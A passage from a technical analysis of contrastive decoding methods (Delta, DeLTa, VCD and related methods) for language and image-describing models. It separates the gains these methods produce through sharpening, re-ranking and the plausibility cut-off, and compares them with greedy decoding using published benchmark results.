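The first part is a temperature change. When the slope c is below 1, the multiplier exceeds 1 and the method sharpens the distribution. At c = 1 the temperature stays the same, and above 1 the method flattens the distribution. If c exceeds 1 + 1/a, the multiplier becomes negative and reverses the order of the tokens, but with a = 0.3 this requires c above 4.3. The remainder adjusts each token's score according to how the impaired run scored it. As long as the multiplier is positive, only the remainder can change the ranking.

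The two toy examples from the earlier sections contain both parts. In the Australian example, with a = 1, the slope is 0.5 and the multiplier is 1.5. In Delta's banana example, with a = 0.3, the slope is 0.29 and the multiplier is 1.21. The table gives the probability of the right answer with each part applied alone, without the plausibility cut-off.

| Example | Unmodified | Sharpening only | Remainder only | Both |
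|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 66.5% | 78.6% | 73.6% | 84.4% |
| Brown banana | 59.2% | 62.8% | 72.2% | 75.5% |

Sharpening accounts for most of the change in the Canberra example but less than half of it in the banana example. The greedy answer is the same in every column.

If the impaired run gives every token the same logit, the slope and the remainder are both zero, and the new logits are (1 + a) times the normal ones. For Delta, with a = 0.3, this is equivalent to sampling at T = 1/1.3 = 0.77, as noted in the previous section.

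Parts of this equivalence are in print. Li and colleagues note that subtracting a uniform distribution turns their method into a search for the most probable text. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, write the contrastive formula in terms of probabilities. The new probability of a token is proportional to

p_normal × (p_normal / p_impaired)ᵃ

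If p_impaired is the same for every token, this reduces to p_normal raised to the power 1 + a, which has the same effect as a temperature of 1/(1 + a).

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More to Solve More*, reach the same relation by describing many sampling methods as adding a signal to the logits with a certain strength. A temperature T below 1 is the case where the signal is the logits themselves and the strength is 1/T − 1, so a strength of 0.3 again gives T = 0.77. They also prove that a weak signal makes the distribution less spread out only if it correlates positively with the logits. In a contrastive method, the signal is the normal logits minus the impaired ones. Their result implies that a weak contrast concentrates probability when the slope c is below 1, provided that the line gives probable tokens more weight. An impaired run that is vaguer than the normal one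 usually meets that condition.

The closest published version of the split is in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). They studied models that pass the text through the same block of layers several times, and used the prediction after the first pass as the impaired run. They divided the contrast into a part parallel to the normal logits, which acts as a temperature, and a part at right angles to them, which re-ranks. They then tested re-ranking alone on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of picking the most plausible ending for a short passage. At a = 0.5, the full method gained 0.76 points with one model and 1.56 with a larger one. Re-ranking alone gained 1.72 and 2.27, so the sharpening reduced the gains.

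That test involved no random sampling. Sharpening could still affect the score because the model compares whole endings using the probabilities of all their tokens, and rescaling the logits changes some of those totals more than others. Sharpening was more useful on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Re-ranking alone reached about the same peak gain there as the full method (2.65 points against 2.47), but it needed a strength of 1.3 rather than 0.9.

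Liu and colleagues also sorted the ARC-Challenge questions by the gap between the model's two best options to see where answers changed. The full method gained between 6.4 and 13.3 points, depending on the model, in the fifth of questions with the smallest gaps, and at most 0.4 points in the fifth with the largest gaps. Re-ranking mostly changes the answer when the two best options are close, which fits the margin condition for Delta in the previous section.

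### What a gain under each decoding rule can mean

These results put different limits on greedy and sampled scores.

| Change to the logits | Greedy score | Sampled score |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | No change | Rises if higher-ranked answers are right more often |
| Remainder too weak to change the top token | No change | Can rise or fall |
| Remainder strong enough to change the top token | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |

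A gain under greedy decoding therefore requires re-ranking, as Delta's gains on SQuAD did. O'Brien and Lewis used greedy decoding for most of their tests, with a small model as the impaired run. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, contrastive decoding raised the accuracy of a 65-billion-parameter model from 51.0% to 56.8%. Temperature cannot explain that gain, nor can it explain their result on TriviaQA, where the method replaced more right answers than wrong ones and the greedy score fell from 72.2% to 69.9%.

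A gain under sampling could come from sharpening, re-ranking or both, and we can't tell which from its size. In the example of four tokens at 0.9 each, suppose each has one rival at 0.1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.77, which sharpens the distribution without re-ranking the tokens, raises the chance of getting all four right from 66% to 80%.

The same change in temperature could also produce gains as large as Delta's. Suppose the right answer is a single token with a probability of 75%, close to the upper limit for R on TriviaQA. If the other 25% is on one other token, T = 0.77 raises the right answer to 80.7%, which closes 23% of the distance to greedy decoding. If it is spread over 25 tokens with 1% each, the right answer rises to 91.6%, which closes 67%. Delta's gains closed 61% of the distance on TriviaQA and 45% on Natural Questions. Both figures fall between the two cases, so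 this much sharpening could be enough to produce them, even without the plausibility cut-off. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) attributes the sampled gains of contrastive methods in image-describing models largely to that cut-off, because it turns sampling into something close to greedy decoding.

If a method's sampled score beats the unmodified model's greedy score, the method has probably changed how the model ranks some answers. For a calibrated model with one-token answers, sharpening alone cannot raise sampled accuracy above greedy accuracy, because sampled accuracy is an average of probabilities that are all at most max p, the probability of the top answer. Delta with sampling beat the unmodified model's greedy score on SQuAD v1.1 but not on TriviaQA.

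The paper by Liu and colleagues reports some gains that sharpening could explain and others that it could not. The largest gain, from 61.88% to 73.33% on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, is an average over sixteen sampled solutions per problem, so part of it may be sharpening. Each solution involves hundreds of token choices, so even a small change in temperature can affect it at many points. Sharpening cannot have contributed to a second gain, from 75.6% to 79.9% on a test of writing short programs, because that test used greedy decoding. The model there was a version of the first without special training for reasoning. For a third model, the chance that a single solution to a competition problem was right fell from 64.8% to 61.9%, while the chance of at least one right solution in ten rose from 82.9% to 86.2%, a pattern that sharpening would not normally produce.

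A gain that appears only under sampling can still come from more than sharper token probabilities. *Steepest Paths First* reports a case that at first looks much like Delta on TriviaQA. The paper isolates one component of the change that reinforcement learning makes to a model. After 20 training steps, this component had raised accuracy on reasoning problems by 7.5 points at T = 1 and lowered it by 1.4 points under greedy decoding. After 100 steps, the sampled gain was 13.5 points and the greedy gain 4.7. To measure how much of the sampled gain came from sharpening, the researchers raised the temperature of the changed model to 1.20, at which its token probabilities were at least as spread out as before training. The sampled gain was still 11.9 points, so most of it came from something other than a lower effective temperature.

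## How much of the gain comes from the plausibility cut-off alone?

Huang and Chen never tested Delta's plausibility cut-off without the subtraction, so either could be responsible for their sampled gains. A control that samples from the unmodified model with only the cut-off applied would help to separate the two. A study of DeLTa, a different method with a similar name, ran this control on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and the cut-off alone scored as well as the full method or slightly better.

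### Why contrastive decoding needs a cut-off

The rule keeps token i only if

pᵢ ≥ b × max p

where max p is the probability of the most probable token and b is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. The probabilities of the remaining tokens are then rescaled to add up to one. In terms of logits, a token stays if its logit is at least z_top + ln b. With the usual b = 0.1, that means within 2.3 of the top logit.

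Li and colleagues added the plausibility cut-off to fix two faults in their contrastive score, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a token's probability under the large model to its probability under the small one. The first fault is that a token can score very high even when both models give it almost no probability. In their example, the right continuation is "1961", but the stray token "NetMessage" scores much higher, at 10.6, because its probability is 3 in a billion under the large model and 8 in 100 trillion under the small one. The second fault is that a token scores close to zero when both models give it a similarly high probability. After the fragment "unic", both give about 99% to the token that completes "unicorn", so it scores only 0.0006, and bad continuations can score higher.

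The cut-off removes "NetMessage" before the scores have any effect. It also keeps "unicorn", because it leaves only one token when the large model gives that token a high enough probability. The other tokens share a probability of 1 − max p, so none of them can reach the threshold of b × max p once max p exceeds 1/(1 + b), which is 90.9% at b = 0.1.

When Li and colleagues removed the cut-off, their output's score on MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, dropped from 0.92 to 0.01. Later contrastive methods have mostly kept the rule, often with the same b. *LoopCD* (2026), a method for models that reuse their layers, sets b to 0.1 for itself and for two contrastive methods used for comparison. Comparisons between such methods hold the cut-off constant, unlike comparisons with ordinary sampling.

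### The same rule under the name min-p

In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed the same rule as a standalone sampling method called min-p. It multiplies the top token's probability by a fixed base value, keeps every token whose probability is at or above the result, and samples from those tokens after rescaling their probabilities. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) gives the same criterion. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that Li and colleagues' constraint is similar, but say the key distinction is that min-p works without a contrast between two models. They recommend a base value between 0.05 and 0.1, which overlaps with the usual settings for Li and colleagues' constraint.

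The two can differ when the temperature is not 1. Common implementations of min-p apply the temperature first, which raises each ratio pᵢ / max p to the power 1/T. The rule then keeps tokens for which

pᵢ ≥ bᵀ × max p

in terms of the original probabilities. With b = 0.1, the effective threshold is 32% of the top token's probability at T = 0.5 and 1% at T = 2. At T = 1, the temperature Huang and Chen used, the order makes no difference.

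Results for min-p therefore show what the cut-off can do without any subtraction. On the GSM8K maths problems, Nguyen and colleagues measured the accuracy of Mistral 7B, an open model with about seven billion weights:

| Sampling method | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 29.56 | 17.51 |
| Top-p | 36.09 | 27.67 |
| Min-p | 35.18 | 30.86 |

At T = 1, the cut-off added 13.35 points. That is more than Delta's gain on any of its question sets, though the task and model differ. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 without a cut-off added almost as much, 12.05 points. Researchers dispute whether min-p is better than other samplers. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) found that they all perform about the same after equal tuning. The dispute matters little here, because the question is how much any cut-off improves on sampling without one.

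### An example with a long tail

The plausibility cut-off never changes the greedy output of an unmodified model, because the most probable token always passes. In a contrastive method, the cut-off can change the greedy output, but only by blocking tokens that the subtraction would otherwise have ranked first.

Sampled accuracy can change a great deal. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 0.5, a second 0.2, and a hundred others 0.003 each, with each answer a single token. Its expected accuracy under ordinary sampling is

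0.5² + 0.2² + 100 × 0.003² = 0.291

With b = 0.1, the threshold is 0.05, so only the first two answers remain. Rescaling raises their probabilities to 0.714 and 0.286. They are still right 50% and 20% of the time, so the expected accuracy becomes

0.714 × 0.5 + 0.286 × 0.2 = 0.414

The cut-off adds 12.3 points and closes 59% of the gap to greedy decoding, which scores 50%. It gives the model no new information and does not change the order of its two best answers. Delta closed a similar share of the gap on TriviaQA (61%), so a gain of that relative size does not require a contrast.

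For one-token answers, a general formula follows from splitting the draws into those the cut-off keeps and those it removes. Let S be the total probability of the tokens it keeps, A the accuracy of draws from those tokens, and B the accuracy of draws from the rest. Sampled accuracy is S × A + (1 − S) × B before the cut-off and A after it, so

gain = (1 − S) × (A − B)

In the example, this is 0.3 × (0.414 − 0.003), or 12.3 points. The gain is large when the tail holds a lot of probability and its tokens are rarely right. It turns negative if the removed tokens are right more often than the remaining ones. If the right answer to a particular question lies in the tail, sampling can no longer produce it.

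The cut-off doesn't remove wrong tokens that have a fairly high probability. If the right token has a probability of 75% and one wrong token has 25%, both pass the threshold of 7.5%, and accuracy stays at 75%. If the 25% is spread over 25 wrong tokens at 1% each, the cut-off removes them all, and sampling becomes as accurate as greedy decoding. A lower temperature would help in both cases. The distribution of the wrong tokens also matters in longer answers. In the earlier example of four correct tokens at 90% each, the cut-off raises the chance of getting all four right from 66% to 100% if every wrong token has less than 9%, but leaves it at 66% if a single wrong token at each step has the full 10%.

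A higher b removes more candidate tokens, and at b = 1 only the top token and any exact ties remain. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* found that text sampled from image-describing models resembled greedy output more closely as b rose.

### An early control on maths problems

In 2023, O'Brien and Lewis tested the cut-off alone on GSM8K by keeping b at 0.1 and setting the strength of the subtraction to zero. For a single sampled answer, the cut-off beat temperature sampling. They had expected this, because removing unlikely tokens brings sampling closer to greedy decoding.

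In their other results, the full method with sampling did about as well as the unmodified model with greedy decoding. With the 65-billion-parameter model, sampled answers were right 44.6% of the time without contrastive decoding and 51.1% with it, while the unmodified model scored 51.0% with greedy decoding. The sampled scores alone suggest a gain of 6.5 points, but a user could get almost the same accuracy by turning sampling off.

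But when O'Brien and Lewis sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, the cut-off alone gave no benefit, whereas the full method raised accuracy from 68.0% to 74.0% with 20 solutions per problem. The cut-off alone probably didn't help because it mainly prevents scattered errors, which rarely lead to the same wrong answer and so seldom change the most common one. The subtraction must have done more than prevent such errors, which is consistent with its 5.8-point gain under greedy decoding on the same problems.

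### DeLTa and its "filter" row

*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on factual questions. Like Delta, DeLTa changes the logits at run time, but it hides no part of the prompt. It uses the stack of layers through which a language model processes text. Normally only the last layer's output is converted into logits, but the same final step can convert any earlier layer's output. The resulting logits approximate what the model would have predicted if it had stopped at that layer.

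Earlier work had found that the right token tends to gain probability in the later layers, and DeLTa tries to extend that trend. For each token, it takes the logits from some starting layer M up to the last layer N and fits a straight line to them by least squares. The new logit is the height of the line at a chosen layer L:

new logit = intercept + slope × L

where L is either N or N + 0.5, half a layer beyond the end of the model. A plausibility cut-off with b = 0.1 then removes unlikely tokens.

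The idea is illustrated by He and colleagues with the capital of Washington State, where a model may score Seattle above Olympia. If Seattle has a logit of 5 in both of the last two layers and Olympia rises from 4 to 4.8, a line through Olympia's two points reaches 5.2 half a layer later, above Seattle. This two-layer version is contrastive decoding with a = 0.5 and the second-to-last layer as the impaired run, since the new logit is 1.5 times the last layer's minus 0.5 times the previous one's.

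He and colleagues added a row called "filter", which applies the cut-off to the raw model without the line, to test whether the cut-off produces most of the gain. They tested three open models: Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers), Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and Mistral-7B (32 layers). The scores are exact-match percentages.

| Model | Dataset | Raw | Filter | DeLTa | Layers in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
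| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 39.1 | 44.1 | 44.1 | 27–28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 50.0 | 53.8 | 53.8 | 31–32 |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 51.3 | 54.5 | 54.1 | 28–32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 11.5 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 27–28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 14.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 31–32 |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 16.0 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 27–32 |

The filter alone raised scores by 3.2 to 5.0 points on TriviaQA and by 1.5 to 2.4 on Natural Questions. Fitting the line added nothing for Qwen and Llama and slightly lowered Mistral's scores. For every model on both datasets, the filter also beat both tested versions of *DoLa* (2023), which contrasts the last layer with an earlier one.

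### Why the scores tie

The ties follow from the choice of layers. In all four tied rows, the fit used only the last two layers, and L was the last layer. A straight line through two points passes exactly through both, so its height at the last layer is the original logit. The paper's formulas confirm this. If u and v are a token's logits in the last two layers, the slope is v − u, the average is (u + v)/2, and the last layer lies half a layer beyond the midpoint. The new logit is therefore

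(u + v)/2 + (v − u)/2 = v

DeLTa then returns the model's own logits, and only the cut-off remains.

He and colleagues used validation data to choose M and L separately for each model and dataset. They tried six starting layers and two values of L, and one of these 12 combinations is equivalent to the filter alone. They chose it for five of the 15 pairings of three models with five datasets. The filter and DeLTa have identical scores in those five cases and in no others. Since both involve random sampling, the exact ties also suggest that the researchers used the same random seed for both.

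The paper's introduction credits DeLTa with gains of up to 5.0% on TriviaQA and 2.4% on Natural Questions. In both cases DeLTa ties with the filter alone, so the filter accounts for the entire gain. The March 2025 preprint also cited Qwen's TriviaQA score as evidence that DeLTa extracts factual knowledge "beyond filtering alone", although the filter alone had the same score. The November 2025 workshop version drops this claim and explains the ties correctly.

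### What else differs from the raw model

The gain from raw to filter combines the effects of the cut-off and a repetition penalty, because the raw model ran without a penalty and every other row had one of 1.2. A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, and in the software library He and colleagues used, this normally includes tokens in the prompt. The penalty can change which token ranks highest, so it could change answers even under greedy decoding. *DoLa* reports that the penalty hurts the unmodified model on StrategyQA and GSM8K. If the same is true on TriviaQA, the cut-off alone contributes more than the gain in the table, but nobody has measured the penalty's effect there. The comparison between filter and DeLTa does not have this problem, because both used the same penalty.

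All rows also used sampling at T = 0.9 with top-k at 50 and top-p at 0.95, settings that He and colleagues attribute to the DoLa paper. The DoLa paper in fact used greedy decoding on the three datasets the two studies share. These sampling settings leave less for the cut-off to remove. In the long-tail example, they raise the raw model's accuracy from 29.1% to 39.5%. Adding the cut-off then raises it to 42.0%, a gain of 2.5 points, compared with 12.3 points without these settings. Mistral 7B's scores on GSM8K show a similar pattern. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, the cut-off added 13.35 points to untruncated sampling at T = 1. In He and colleagues' test, the filter row was only 4.8 points above the raw model's 31.0%.

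The paper reports no results for greedy decoding, so it cannot show whether the filter or DeLTa beats this simplest alternative. It can only show how much of the gain over one sampled baseline comes from each.

### Where DeLTa beats the filter

DeLTa did better on questions that require a chain of reasoning. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

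| Model | Dataset | Raw | Filter | DeLTa | DeLTa minus filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | StrategyQA | 76.9 | 78.1 | 81.2 | +3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | StrategyQA | 64.0 | 66.0 | 72.1 | +6.1 |
| Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | 65.3 | 69.7 | 72.5 | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 78.7 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 42.8 | 47.8 | 50.1 | +2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 31.0 | 35.8 | 38.2 | +2.4 |

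The filter alone accounts for a quarter of Llama's gain on StrategyQA, but about two-thirds of Llama's and Mistral's gains on GSM8K. Qwen's tie on GSM8K is another case where the fit used two layers and returned the original logits.

The GSM8K differences are weak evidence that the cut-off helps. The test set has 1,319 problems, so a single score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and chance could easily produce a difference of 2.3 or 2.4 points. The StrategyQA results are stronger evidence, because all three models improved and Llama's gain is large.

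Even there, DeLTa did not extrapolate past the end of the model. Validation chose L = N in 13 of the 15 cases, including all six in this table. With more than two layers, the line then smooths the logits instead of extending the trend. For Qwen and Mistral on StrategyQA, which used four layers, the formula works out as

new logit = 0.7 × last + 0.4 × second-to-last + 0.1 × third-to-last − 0.2 × fourth-to-last

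This mixture can re-rank the tokens and sharpen the distribution. Comparing the methods under greedy decoding, or running the filter at a lower temperature, would help separate the two effects. DeLTa also had the advantage of tuning M and L on validation data, while the filter's b stayed at 0.1.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the filter helped only one of the three models. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 44.0% to 46.9% for Llama, but fell from 64.1% to 60.7% for Qwen and from 53.8% to 40.9% for Mistral. DeLTa beat the filter with all three models, but Mistral did best with neither method. Mistral's share of true answers rose by 3.1 points with the filter, but its share of informative answers fell by 14.2, which explains part of its loss. When a popular falsehood is the most probable answer, as it often is on these questions,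 the tokens that pass the cut-off may be right no more often than those it removes. The repetition penalty could also have contributed to the losses.

The results were better on a Japanese version of TruthfulQA, where He and colleagues used chat versions of the same models and another language model graded the answers. The filter gained 1.8 points with Qwen, 6.5 with Mistral and 2.0 with Llama, while DeLTa gained 6.7, 7.7 and 3.4.

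### What the filter row implies for Delta

Delta's gains of 7.84 points on TriviaQA and 2.55 on Natural Questions come from a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is closely related to the Llama model in the DeLTa study. In the DeLTa study, the filter row gained 3.8 and 2.4 points on the same two datasets, even though its baseline already used top-k, top-p and a lower temperature. Delta's sampled baseline had T = 1, and Huang and Chen mention neither top-k nor top-p, so the cut-off probably had more of the tail to remove. It could plausibly have produced most of Delta's gain on both datasets. However, the prompts and the repetition penalty also differ between the studies, so we cannot work out the exact share from the DeLTa scores.

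## What did the same controls show in models that describe images?

Delta's forerunner, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), is designed for models that take an image and a text prompt. Researchers have tested VCD and similar methods on several models, comparing them with both greedy decoding and the plausibility cut-off used alone. These are the most direct tests of whether gains under sampling come from reduced randomness.

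### Three methods and two tests

VCD combines the logits for an image and for a noisy copy of it with the general contrastive formula, usually at a = 1 with a cut-off of 0.1. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image and puts a misleading instruction before the prompt, for instance that the model is "a confused object detector". Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the image tokens that received the least attention in the model's early layers for its impaired run, and leaves the original image and prompt unchanged. All three methods assume that the impaired run will favour invented objects, which the subtraction can then suppress.

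POPE is a set of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is "yes" for half of them. Its three subsets differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random subset picks them at random, the popular subset uses objects that are common in the whole image collection, and the adversarial subset uses objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. Accuracy counts a wrong "yes", which is a hallucination, the same as a wrong "no", which is an oversight.

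CHAIR measures invented objects in captions by checking each object mentioned against the image's labels. CHAIR-S is the percentage of captions with at least one invented object, and CHAIR-I is the percentage of object mentions that are invented. Lower is better for both. A model can lower its score by writing less, so some researchers also report recall, the share of the labelled objects that the captions mention.

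Sampling also lowers accuracy in models that describe images. Chen and colleagues, cited earlier for their work on chart questions, found that greedy decoding was more accurate than top-p sampling on POPE for all four models they tested. One of them, MiniGPT-4, lost 16.2 points of accuracy under sampling.

### The cut-off alone on yes/no questions

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, NeurIPS 2025) illustrates the cut-off with one POPE question. When asked whether an image contains a cell phone, the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. "No" is correct, so on this question greedy decoding is always right and sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. With b = 0.1, the threshold is 9.12%, so the cut-off removes "yes". Sampling then always returns the right answer, without any contrast between images.

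They tested this on POPE questions about images from GQA, where the models answer "yes" and "no" roughly equally often. The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B in percent, with sampling in every column except the last.

| Subset | Unmodified | Cut-off only | VCD | ICD | SID | Greedy, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.8 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 89.4 |
| Popular | 77.3 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 84.0 |
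| Adversarial | 75.1 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 76.3 | 80.9 |

Two other models bring the number of combinations of model and subset to nine. The cut-off alone gained 1.2 to 1.6 points in each, although the paper's text puts the improvement at about 2.5%. ICD did worse than the cut-off alone in all nine, and SID did better in only one. VCD did better in all nine, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. On average the cut-off gained 1.4 points and VCD gained 2.0, so the cut-off could account for about 70% of VCD's gain. Yin and colleagues write that it accounts for "nearly all" of the gains, which is too strong for VCD.

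They also write that the cut-off reduces sampling to greedy search. This is true in the cell phone example, but in the table above, greedy decoding scored 4.0 to 5.4 points higher than the cut-off alone. On a yes/no question, the cut-off removes the less likely answer only if its probability is below 9.1%, so it can add at most 9.1 points on any one question. It adds nothing when the two answers have similar probabilities, which is where sampling does the most damage.

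The ICD results contain odd ties much like those in the DeLTa study. On all six subsets of POPE questions from two other image collections, COCO and A-OKVQA, LLaVA-1.5-7B with ICD matched the cut-off alone to the last reported digit in accuracy, F1 and share of "yes" answers. Unless someone copied a row by mistake, the misleading instruction had no measurable effect there, and all of ICD's effect came from the cut-off.

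### Why VCD gains on one subset and loses on another

Yin and colleagues also ran VCD and SID with greedy decoding, where the cut-off cannot improve the unmodified model's answers. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B went in opposite directions on two subsets:

| Method | COCO random: accuracy | COCO random: "yes" answers | GQA adversarial: accuracy | GQA adversarial: "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
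| Greedy | 87.1 | 39.2 | 80.9 | 54.0 |
| Greedy with VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 78.0 | 63.3 |
| Greedy with SID | 87.9 | 42.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 |

The correct share of "yes" answers is 50%. The unmodified model said "yes" too rarely on the COCO subset, so a push towards "yes" corrected more answers than it made wrong. On the GQA subset the model already said "yes" too often, and the same push lowered accuracy.

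The push comes from the impaired run. When the image is noisy, the model often fails to see the object and answers "no". On the COCO subset, it said "yes" to only 28.2% of questions about noisy images. Subtracting a run that leans towards "no" moves the answer towards "yes", whether or not the object is there. For a yes/no question, let m be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", also called the log-odds. At a = 1,

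new m = 2 × normal m − noisy m

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 40% with the clean image and 20% with the noisy one. The log-odds are −0.41 and −1.39, so VCD's new log-odds are 0.57 and the probability of "yes" rises to 64%. If the object is absent, VCD has turned a correct greedy answer into a hallucination.

Yin and colleagues imitated this push toward "yes" with two crude methods that use no second run. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. On the COCO random subset, the first scored 87.6% and the second 89.6%, compared with 88.6% for VCD.

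A later study, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, used an even simpler substitute. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues replaced the contrast with a single constant, added to the log-odds of "yes" on all 9,000 COCO questions. The best constant, 0.84, gave 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding alone, 85.04% for VCD and ICD, and 85.89% for SID. The researchers chose the constant on the same questions they scored, which inflates its accuracy slightly, but a single number fitted to 9,000 questions is unlikely to overfit much.

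Bendre and colleagues also checked whether the contrast affects false answers differently from true ones. With the clean image, the model said "yes" correctly 3,453 times and falsely 257 times. A useful correction would lower the log-odds of "yes" for the false answers. VCD raised them in 96.5% of those cases, by 3.32 on average, almost as much as the 3.60 for the correct answers. To check that the test could detect a selective correction, they ran it on an artificial one built to suppress "yes" when the object was probably absent, and the test easily detected it.

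On GQA, VCD lowered greedy accuracy on all three subsets with both LLaVA models, so it made the ranking of the two answers worse overall, but its sampled accuracy was still slightly higher than that of the cut-off alone. Sharpening could explain this small lead, since doubling the normal log-odds has the same effect as halving the temperature, which helps on the close calls that the cut-off does not affect. A control at lower temperature would test this, but Yin and colleagues did not run one.

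The losses also occur on other types of yes/no question. MME covers 14 tasks, including counting, colour and position, and pairs each image with two questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". With greedy decoding, VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5's perception score from 1,475 to 1,390. With sampling, VCD raised the score from 1,282 to 1,362, but the cut-off alone raised it to 1,392.

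### Invented objects in captions

A bias towards "yes" cannot help with captions, because the model isn't answering yes/no questions. Yin and colleagues found that captions contained invented objects more often with VCD, which raised CHAIR-S from 21.6 to 25.4 under greedy decoding and from 23.2 to 25.8 under sampling. The cut-off alone lowered the sampled score slightly, from 23.2 to 22.4.

Bendre and colleagues ran a larger comparison in which three models each wrote detailed descriptions of 500 COCO images. The table gives their CHAIR-S scores. Every row except the greedy one used sampling at T = 1.

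| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling, cut-off only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best with every model. The cut-off alone closed 54% of the gap to greedy decoding with LLaVA-1.5 and more than 90% with the other two models. VCD and SID used the same cut-off, so the difference between their scores and those of the cut-off alone is the effect of the subtraction. In VCD, the subtraction worsened CHAIR-S by 3.8, 5.3 and 3.8 points across the three models. In SID, it worsened the score with two models and improved it by 1.6 points with LLaVA-1.5. A score near 50% on 500 captions has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so SID's improvement is weak evidence. VCD's losses are more convincing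 because they recur with all three models.

To see how far the cut-off moves sampled text towards greedy text, the researchers compared answers to 60 open-ended questions. They measured similarity as the number of distinct tokens two answers share divided by the number that appear in either, so answers with identical vocabularies score 1. For LLaVA-1.5, the similarity between sampled and greedy answers was 0.34 without a cut-off, 0.41 at b = 0.1, 0.58 at b = 0.8 and 0.97 at b = 1. Similarity to another ordinary sample stayed between 0.28 and 0.35 throughout. At the usual setting of 0.1, the cut-off removes about half of the excess hallucination, but the wording is still far from greedy output. This is probably because many of the invented objects start with an improbable token, which the cut-off blocks without forcing the rest of the text to match greedy output.

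Their last control replaced the contrastive adjustment with random noise. They measured the mean and spread of VCD's adjustments to the logits of LLaVA-1.5, drew random numbers with the same mean and spread, and kept the cut-off. Averaged over three runs, CHAIR-S was 51.4 with noise and 57.2 with VCD. Noise matched to SID scored 51.5, compared with 51.8 for SID. On this test, any information VCD and SID extract from the impaired run was no more useful than noise.

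Captions were 2 points more accurate with random noise than with the cut-off alone, which scored 53.4. This is puzzling, because noise adds no information and if anything makes the choice of token more random. Some of the difference is presumably chance, and SID's 1.6-point lead over the cut-off may be chance as well.

Bendre and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of the model's internal layers covers only LLaVA-1.5 and yes/no questions. They also note that CHAIR misses hallucinated objects outside its vocabulary of 80 kinds of object and a fixed list of synonyms. They leave open whether newer methods or larger models would behave the same way.

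### VCD's own tests under greedy decoding

The VCD paper reports a gain under every decoding strategy tested, including greedy decoding. The tests used LLaVA-1.5 on the random subset of POPE's COCO questions.

| Decoding | Without VCD | With VCD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.10 | 88.49 | +1.39 |
| Top-k, T = 0.7 | 85.17 | 87.94 | +2.77 |
| Top-p | 84.91 | 87.82 | +2.91 |
| Top-k, T = 1 | 83.04 | 87.49 | +4.45 |
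| Top-k, T = 1.5 | 79.28 | 86.97 | +7.69 |

Yin and colleagues reproduced the gain under greedy decoding almost exactly, and reduced randomness cannot explain it. But the gain grows with the randomness of the baseline, from 1.39 points to 7.69, so a reader who saw only the last row would overestimate the benefit more than fivefold.

The greedy gain also comes from the subset where answering "yes" more often helps. With VCD, recall rose from 76.3% to 84.6%, and precision, the share of "yes" answers that were right, fell from 97.3% to 91.8%. Since half the objects were absent, those figures imply that the model answered "yes" to 2.1% of questions about absent objects without VCD and 7.6% with it. Accuracy improved because the model missed fewer objects that were present, even though its hallucination rate more than tripled.

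The developers' tests on MME also suggest that most of the gain comes from the cut-off. With sampling and no cut-off, VCD's perception score was 1,299, close to the 1,279 they measured for ordinary sampling. The score rose to 1,341 at b = 0.1 and 1,474 at b = 0.5, almost the same as the 1,475 that Yin and colleagues measured for plain greedy decoding. When the developers varied the contrast strength from 0.25 to 1, the score stayed between 1,313 and 1,341.

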